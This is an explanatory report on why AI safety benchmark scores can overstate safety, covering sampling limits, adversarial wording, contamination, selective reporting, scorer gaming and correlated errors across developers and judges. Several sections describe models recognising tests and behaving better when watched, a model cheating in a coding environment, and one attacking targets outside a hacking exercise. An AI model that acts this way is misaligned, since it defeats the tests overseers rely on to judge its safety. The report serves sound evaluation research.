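Part of each gap is probably chance. If a model is truly 90% safe in each of ten categories, with 50 prompts per category, its best measured category will still beat its worst by about 13 points on average. The 16.8-point gap could be mostly noise if the categories are small, but noise of that kind can't plausibly explain the 47-point gap. Some categories may simply be harder than others, and the study has no information about which ones the developers trained on, so its results are consistent with overfitting but don't prove it.

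### The same requests in adversarial wording

AILuminate allows a more direct comparison because MLCommons has tested models on the same harmful requests with and without adversarial wording. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in the first results, from October 2025, the average safety score across 39 text models fell by 19.8 percentage points under adversarial wording. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three models had earned "Very Good" under plain wording, but none did better than "Good" under adversarial wording. Four models kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. MLCommons withheld the models' names, so these results don't show which developers' scores fell least.

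The newer results, from October 2026, do name the models. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with openly available weights from seven developers, using 24 requests for each of 11 hazards. Unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, much less than in 2025, but the two results aren't comparable because the models, prompts, adversarial methods and judge all changed. Hazards with very good plain scores lost the most:

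| Hazard | Unsafe replies, plain wording | Unsafe replies, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

Under adversarial wording, the rates for all 11 hazards lay between 14.8% and 22.7%, so the best categories lost most of their advantage. Maple and colleagues suggest that models refuse plain requests most often in these categories, which leaves adversarial wording the most refusals to get around.

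The winner's curse may explain a little of this. The 1.6% for violent crimes comes from 3 unsafe replies out of 192. Chance could easily produce so few if the true rate were 4%, but hardly if it were 17%.

The models differed sharply. Adversarial wording raised unsafe replies by about 21 points on average in the three smaller models. But three of the five larger ones, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under adversarial wording than under plain wording. Those three may be robust, they may not have understood some of the requests, or the judge may have misread their replies. They may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack, including harmless requests phrased in the same style. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. If the models did learn to refuse this way, their better scores would come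 partly from recognizing the form of the test, which is the failure to expect near the top of the scale.

All these rates are uncertain because the judge makes errors. On a sample of replies that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe replies would give every model a measured rate of at least 37.9%, about twice the average that Maple and colleagues report even for adversarial wording. The labeled sample probably had a larger share of hard cases than the benchmark, where many replies may be plain refusals. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

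### What a perfect score can prove

A model that gives no unsafe replies to n test prompts may still have a positive unsafe rate p. If the prompts behave like independent draws, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this decades-old statistical bound to safety tests. After 520 prompts without a failure, the unsafe rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 5,700 unsafe replies per million requests of that kind.

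The bound applies to one model that takes the test once. If fifty models take it, a buyer who notices the one with a clean result has to allow for the other tries. The Bonferroni correction does this by replacing 5% with 5% ÷ 50:

| Prompts, none failed | Upper bound, one try | Upper bound, best of fifty tries |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.7% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 1.3% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.33% |
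| 12,000 | 0.025% | 0.058% |

The correction makes the bound only about 2.3 times looser, which a long test can easily make up for. The correction doesn't help if developers tuned their models to the prompts.

Kaur argues that a clean result, with no unsafe responses, can be strong evidence when the harm is fairly common. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's unsafe rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts them by a factor of only 1.3. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a clean result on 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or 299,572 if the rate is one in 100,000. None of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has more than 2,100 prompts.

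Even these figures are optimistic when test writers produce many prompts from the same template, because a model tends to treat similar prompts alike. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A larger benchmark wouldn't remove the most serious limit. The bound covers only requests like those in the test, and Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to real use, it says nothing about real use. For example, suppose that the 520 prompts represent 90% of the harmful requests a chatbot will receive, and that the other 10% are of a kind the test leaves out. The unsafe rate across all harmful requests could then be as high as

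0.9 × 0.57% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.5%

Nearly all of that comes from the missing 10%. If ten developers all got clean results on the same 520 prompts, the limit would still be 10.5% for each of them, because the same 10% would be missing every time.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts had little in common with the queries. The test prompts therefore don't resemble ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

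Testers who adapt to the model can sometimes learn more than a fixed set of prompts would reveal. Suppose a testing team gets harmful output from 90% of models that have a dangerous flaw and from 10% of models that don't. One failure by the team then cuts the odds that the model has the flaw by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful reply to give equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand replies.

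Testers need to know their success rates, so they have to try their methods on models known to have the flaw and on others without it. Kaur finds that laboratories often build flawed models for comparison but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. The success rate would also be misleading if the new model, unlike the comparison models, behaved better whenever it detected a test.

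## What changes when developers or models respond to the benchmark on purpose?

When a developer or a model exploits a benchmark on purpose, adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same trick can work on every prompt. Researchers have documented several conditions that make this exploitation possible. For example, material from one coding benchmark reached the training data of at least three companies, and models from several developers can often tell a test from real use. There is much less evidence on how much any of this has raised published safety scores.

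### Where the motive comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant sort adversarial Goodhart by where the agent's motive comes from. Under Campbell's law, the developer already has its own goal, G_A, such as an early launch. With the regulator's metric in mind, it chooses among its models by ranking them on M_A = G_A × X, where X again raises the score without making the model safer.

Suppose a company has four equally safe versions of a model. Two would earn it $3 million each and two would earn $1 million each. In each pair, the test overrates one version (X = +1) and underrates the other (X = −1). The developer's metric is then 3, −3, 1 and −1, which is uncorrelated with earnings across the four versions. But the regulator passes only the two overrated versions, and the one with the higher metric earns more. A company that picks the version with the highest metric therefore gets a $3 million version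 approved. The test's error could get that version approved even if it were slightly less safe than the others.

A cobra effect starts with a reward. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Here the reward adds the regulator's metric to the developer's own goal:

new G_A = old G_A + M_R

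In a normal cobra effect, the developer raises M_R by changing something that the regulator had treated as fixed or hadn't noticed. A filter that blocks only the test's typical phrasing would be an example if the designers had never varied the phrasing. In a non-causal cobra effect, the developer just selects more aggressively among its models, which worsens regressional or extremal effects. An example is testing many private variants and publishing the best score, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

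The cobra effect probably describes most benchmark gaming better than Campbell's law does, because buyers and regulators who reward high scores create it whether or not they mean to. If the reward disappeared, a company that only wanted the score would stop gaming the benchmark, but a company in a hurry to launch would still look for versions that pass when they shouldn't.

### Contamination

Contamination can happen unintentionally. SWE-bench Verified, which tests capability rather than safety, is a well-documented case across competing developers. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks for a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. Companies train on open-source code, so the original fixes can easily end up in their training data.

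In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. To look for contamination, it had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a code comment from the original fix word for word.

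OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes or checked for features missing from the description. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's six-month gain. The effect of memorization could therefore be large enough to matter, though this comparison doesn't prove that it produced the gain.

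The traces don't show whether a company trained on the tasks deliberately, because copying public code in bulk would leave the same traces.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Even by the lower of its two counts of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken ones. Some of those had tests lax enough to accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in the benchmark it replaced, so the replacement became unreliable mainly for other reasons.

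Contamination could help a model even more on a safety test than on a coding test, because a model that recognizes a published harmful prompt usually only has to refuse, while a coding model has to remember a particular fix. This is an inference from how safety tests award points, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks neither support nor contradict it.

### Training on the tested task

A developer responds to a test more deliberately when it trains on the kind of task the test contains. OpenAI reports doing this for its own safety tests, using GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models to resist prompt injection and to measure their resistance. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect attacks in these tests, up from 96.23%. Some of the gain probably carries over to real use, since criminals may try similar attacks. The figure doesn't measure resistance to attacks unlike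 GPT-Red's, although OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, test the model.

Causal Goodhart occurs when training changes how a model reacts to the wording of a request but not the model's willingness to help with harm. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on overtly alarming words and contain many near-duplicates, so models can refuse based on vocabulary instead of intent.

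Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, however people word them. Its developer then trains it to refuse requests with alarming words, which cuts compliance to 1% for those and leaves the rest at 10%. If 90% of the test prompts contain such words, the measured rate falls to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If only 30% of harmful requests in real use contain them, the real rate is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

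Users are somewhat safer, but the score shows a fivefold improvement when the real rate has fallen by about a quarter.

General test-taking skill has a similar effect. A model might learn that a short request with an obvious moral problem is usually a test question, and answer such requests with special care. Its scores would then rise on every test written in that style.

### Reporting only favorable results

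A company can also choose which results to publish, and so look safer without changing its models. Companies sometimes drop tests for legitimate reasons, as when OpenAI retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company dropped a test for a reason like that or to make its results look better.

How much room this leaves depends on how far benchmarks disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July audit of benchmarks for AI agents, ran three of them on the same 18 models from eight developers. R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in outside content, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Some of the scores, where 1 is best, were:

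| Model | R-Judge (harmless records labeled safe) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on this R-Judge measure. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which helps weak models. In the full results, each of the eight developers has a model among the top five on at least one of the three benchmarks, so any of them could have published a good safety score by choosing which benchmark to report.

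The disagreement doesn't invalidate the benchmarks, because they test different behaviors. Benchmarks of similar behavior can rank models similarly. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of jailbreak resistance, which also measures compliance with harmful requests. They ran each model only once per benchmark, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

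Small selections of models can also suggest patterns that aren't real. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of randomly chosen sets of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Tuning to the scorer

A developer shows the clearest intent when it tunes a model to the scoring rule itself. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines how many of the unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right:

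F1 = 2 × (unsafe records flagged) ÷ (all records flagged + all unsafe records)

Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time flags all n records, including the πn that deserve it, so its score is

2πn ÷ (n + πn) = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 without reading any of them. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. If 90% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.947.

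A developer could raise the score more subtly by flagging borderline records. Flagging one more record with probability p of being unsafe adds 2p to the top of the F1 fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, so the score rises whenever p is greater than F1 ÷ 2. A model with a score of 0.70 gains by flagging any record that has more than a 35% chance of being unsafe, including many that are probably harmless. If a company used such a model to monitor its AI agents, the model would stop a lot of legitimate work.

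Scoring by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe records with accuracy on unsafe ones, would prevent this because a constant answer would score 0.5, the same as guessing. Keeping the prompts secret wouldn't, since the developer only needs to know the scoring rule and roughly how common unsafe records are. Wang and colleagues show that developers could game the headline score, but not that any developer has.

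### Why rivals make abstaining costly

Competition strengthens the incentive for each of these responses because a company that abstains looks less safe than competitors that don't. Suppose ten equally safe companies compete for a contract worth 10, which the buyer divides among those with the best safety score. If nobody games the test, each earns 1. A company that games it alone, at a cost of 2, wins the whole contract and nets 8, a gain of 7. With only two companies, gaming alone would raise the payoff from 5 to 8, a gain of 3.

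An expensive trick can spread only so far, because the companies that use it split the same prize. If gaming the test costs 2, five companies that do it would each win 2 and break even, and a sixth would make it a loss. If it costs 0.5, all ten companies can profit from it, but each nets 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have earned had everyone abstained. So the responses that take the least money and effort should spread furthest. Leaving public test items in the training data takes less work than removing them, and leaving a bad result out of a report takes almost no work.

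The example leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if someone discovers the trick. It also assumes that developers are competing for the best score. Where a safety test only sets a pass mark, the temptation is greatest for developers whose models would otherwise narrowly fail.

A company that avoided contamination by removing every SWE-bench task from its training data would probably have scored below rivals that didn't, and readers would have mistaken the difference for weaker ability. When OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, it asked other developers to stop too. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, thinks that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Real progress could produce the same scores. Outside testers would struggle to tell which is happening, because they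 rely on companies for voluntary access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to "stay on their good side".

### Models that recognize tests

A model can exploit a test even if its developer doesn't intend it. OpenAI calls it metagaming when a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it faces, much as a tabletop player might use knowledge their character lacks. Evaluation awareness is the related ability to recognize a test as a test. Training supplies the reward, as the bounty does in the cobra effect, and the model learns to use whatever cues predict it. Even if a model has no hidden aims and has only learned to be more careful in situations that resemble a test, its score will overstate how safe it is elsewhere.

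Testers have measured evaluation awareness in several developers' models. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* covers 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes Apollo's 2026 figures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describe Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

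| Model | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Reasoning that shows awareness of an alignment test | 14% of samples |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Stated awareness, over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Stated awareness at very high reasoning effort | 27.7% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Stated awareness at the same effort | 41.1% of samples |
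| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 32% of audit transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% of audit transcripts |

Results from different tests aren't comparable, but GPT-6 Astra exceeds GPT-5.5 on the same measure, and Mythos 5.2 exceeds Opus 5. The pattern extends beyond these two companies. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's summary of its findings, reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of awareness Apollo had seen as of May 2026.

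Models can probably recognize tests more often than they say so, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words. Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outscored its predecessors. These figures measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Asking also doesn't always reveal what a model has picked up. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six open models from four families, a simple classifier could separate test prompts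 from real ones using the models' internal signals.

### What recognition does to a score

The effect on a benchmark depends on whether a model behaves differently once it recognizes a test. Suppose it gives unsafe answers 5% of the time in ordinary use, but only 1% of the time when it detects a test. If it detects a share a of the prompts, its expected measured rate is

a × 1% + (1 − a) × 5%

Behavior in real use hasn't changed, but the rate is 3% at a = 0.5, which on average meets the 3% cutoff of the 400-prompt test, and 1.4% at a = 0.9.

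There is some evidence that models behave differently when told they are being benchmarked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice ran the experiment within a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

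Results for harmful requests are harder to interpret. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same HarmBench requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes these models more careful, not just the prospect of being graded.

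A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In tests for OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its environment might be simulated. The institute doesn't know whether this influenced the attacks, but if the model attacked only targets it believed were fake, the exercise would exaggerate the danger.

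Two other results suggest that awareness doesn't explain all good behavior. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in Apollo's tests when it showed awareness, but Apollo attributes this to differences between the test environments. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. When OpenAI left out cases where either model voiced awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced awareness doesn't seem to explain it, though unvoiced awareness still could.

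Testers treat a model's high awareness of being tested as a reason to discount a good result. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of limited testing time. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's explanation, which cites high levels of stated awareness. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated tests. In both cases, a good score may reflect familiarity with testing.

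### Whether shared formats teach the same cues

If different developers' models recognize tests by the same features, they could all behave unusually well on the same benchmark, and agreement among their scores would be less reassuring. Nayan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that format is such a feature. They tested Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 5,733 prompts that combined benchmark-style or casual wording with test or real-use contexts. The models had scored 0.676 and 0.644, respectively, on ordinary transcripts, but both scored about 0.5 on these prompts, which is no better than guessing. Both models classified nearly all the benchmark-style prompts as tests, including those that were real requests.

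Larger models share some cues too. Li and colleagues had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge transcripts of real use that the same models had written. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Since every transcript came from real use, the judges were responding to something else, and further checks pointed mainly to writing style.

Models overlap only partly in how they recognize tests. A question that brought out one model's awareness of being tested often worked poorly on another. On a benchmark of realistic office tasks, GPT-5.4 more often judged whether it was being tested by the underlying task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of a test. Nayan and colleagues also found that harmless rewording helped some models recognize tests and made it harder for others.

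None of these studies shows that shared benchmarks taught models the cues they use to recognize tests. This is plausible because public benchmarks and papers about them appear in the web text that developers train on. In the study by Nayan and colleagues, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved recognition more than model size did, which also suggests that training plays a role. But people recognize tests too, and on an earlier set of such transcripts the human baseline scored 0.819, while the best open model scored 0.714. Many tests may look like tests to any competent reader, in which case models would recognize the same ones even if their developers had never trained on a benchmark.

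## Why do different developers' errors line up instead of cancelling?

Different developers make similar errors because they face the same tests and judges, train on much of the same text, borrow one another's methods and neglect the same risks. Models from rival companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent, although most of the evidence comes from knowledge questions and forecasts, not safety tests. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap needs a special explanation, and none has directly tested whether tuning to a shared safety benchmark adds to it.

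### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose that N developers' scores each have an error with standard deviation σ, and that any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides the total by N²:

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding developers shrinks only the part with N in it, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

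The effective number of independent models, N_eff, is how many unrelated errors would have an average with the same variance. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives

N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

which can't exceed 1/ρ. Survey statisticians have long used this formula to allow for neighbors who give similar answers. For AI models, it gives these values:

| Correlation between errors, ρ | 3 models count as | 10 models count as | Limit for any number |
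|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the four-part score, the common error c produces this correlation. Nobody knows its size in advance, so we can treat it as random, along with the chance error e and the error d that is specific to one developer. If the three are unrelated, then

ρ = variance of c ÷ (variance of c + variance of d + variance of e)

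Suppose c is typically 2 percentage points, d is 1 point and e is half a point. Then ρ is 0.76. One company's score is typically off by 2.3 points, and the average of fifty companies' scores is still typically off by 2.0 points.

### A gap that five models share

Averages help show how safe the industry is overall, but a hospital that uses one chatbot to check another needs to know how often both fail on the same request.

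Suppose that 2% of requests are of a kind that no benchmark tests, and that each of five models gives an unsafe answer to half of them. The models answer everything else safely, so each has an overall failure rate of 1%. If the failures were independent, all five models would fail on the same request with probability

0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

Because the failures all fall in the same gap, the actual probability is

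0.02 × 0.5^5 = 0.000625

or about 6 in 10,000. If one model has just given an unsafe answer, a second model will fail on the same request half the time, not 1% of the time. The correlation between two models' failures is 0.49, and the five models count as about 1.7.

The models' failures in this example are correlated only because all five developers neglected the same 2% of requests. The developers did not copy each other, and within that 2% their models fail independently. If each developer had neglected a different 2%, each model would still fail on 1% of requests, but no two models would fail on the same request.

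The shared benchmark would give all five models a perfect score because it has no prompts from the gap. Each score would be wrong by one percentage point, and so would their average.

A single careful developer makes simultaneous failures much rarer. If one of the five models failed on only 1% of the requests in the gap, all five would fail together about once in 80,000 requests, fifty times less often.

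### Do rival companies' models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects from two public leaderboards. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Actual agreement |
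|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The chance figure is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance predicts. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

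Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5. Shared company and architecture mattered more on Hugging Face.

These figures can't replace ρ in the formula for the effective number, because they measure how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two students who have never met will often pick the same one.

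Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that is closer to ρ:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Mania and colleagues also calculated this expected share for ImageNet models. When two models are equally accurate, k equals the correlation between their errors.

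The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, and counts different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

The correlation of 0.77 in the table above comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers were already known, so Spiro could calculate each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. At the average of 0.77, the three count as

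3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

All three also overestimated "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Removing the 27% of questions whose answers had probably leaked into training data left the correlation at 0.78. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Evidence about safety failures is thinner. The most worrying result comes from *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a test of 34 models on clinical questions. Dangerous errors clustered in a small set of questions. All 34 models got the worst one wrong, and 33 chose an answer that counted as high-risk. A doctor who consulted several models on that question would have found them in agreement. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60% across six set-ups, including some that gave the models evidence or let them search for it.

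*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared models' rates of unsafe answers across five categories of harm. Most models were weak in the same categories. The correlation was 0.97 between the rates of a very small Qwen model and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.13 between those of a larger Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence in either direction because, with only five categories, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. Jailbreaks that work on one model are more likely to work on another if the two process prompts similarly, but *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against heavily safety-trained models.

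### Judges with the same weaknesses

Developers who optimize for the same benchmark also share its judge. When the judge is a language model, its mistakes may resemble those of the models it grades. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues found the same kind of bias with 9 judges and 39 models, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

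If safety judges behave the same way, a model may answer a veiled request because it doesn't recognize the danger, and a judge with the same weakness may label the answer safe. The benchmark would then miss the failure for every developer whose model has that weakness, even though it includes a prompt that exposes it.

A panel of judges, like AILuminate's, helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have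 produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence in a panel of ten openly available judges, which was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families didn't reliably prevent correlated errors. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, not far above the average of 0.24 for different models.

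### Shared data and copied methods

All the large developers train on a great deal of the public web. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show with a simple example how shared data can make otherwise accurate models fail together. Suppose that a rare group makes up a fraction p of the population, and that five developers train on the same random sample of 1/p cases. The probability that the sample has nobody from the group is

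(1 − p)^(1/p) ≈ 37%

for small p. In that event, none of the five models has any evidence about the group, and all of them can fail on it while remaining accurate overall. If each developer had drawn its own sample of that size, all five would have missed the group only 0.7% of the time.

Training each model with a different random seed can't fix errors that come from the sample, though it can help with those that come from randomness in training. The theory concerns simple yes/no classifiers, but an AI company has the same difficulty if the public web has few examples of some kind of harm.

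Spiro offers limited evidence that models pick up shared biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to forecast too high or too low on much the same topics as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five topics.

A controlled experiment suggests that shared data isn't the main reason models fail on the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used small models, each trained on one of 25 datasets, with three separate training runs per dataset. Each resulting model went through the same safety training twice, which gave 150 models. The researchers then gave every model the same 3,212 harmful requests, disguised to get past its safeguards, and compared which requests succeeded on each model.

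| What two models shared before safety training | Correlation between the prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The same training run | 0.98 |
| The same dataset, but separate runs | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.78 |

Sharing a dataset added only 0.03 to the correlation. The dataset mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation between models, with a wide margin of error. Models that shared neither the run nor the dataset still failed on largely the same prompts. The remaining correlation must come from other things they had in common, such as safety training, model design, or disguises that work on nearly every model. These models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and some of the datasets may have drawn on the same web pages, so data could matter more or less in commercial models.

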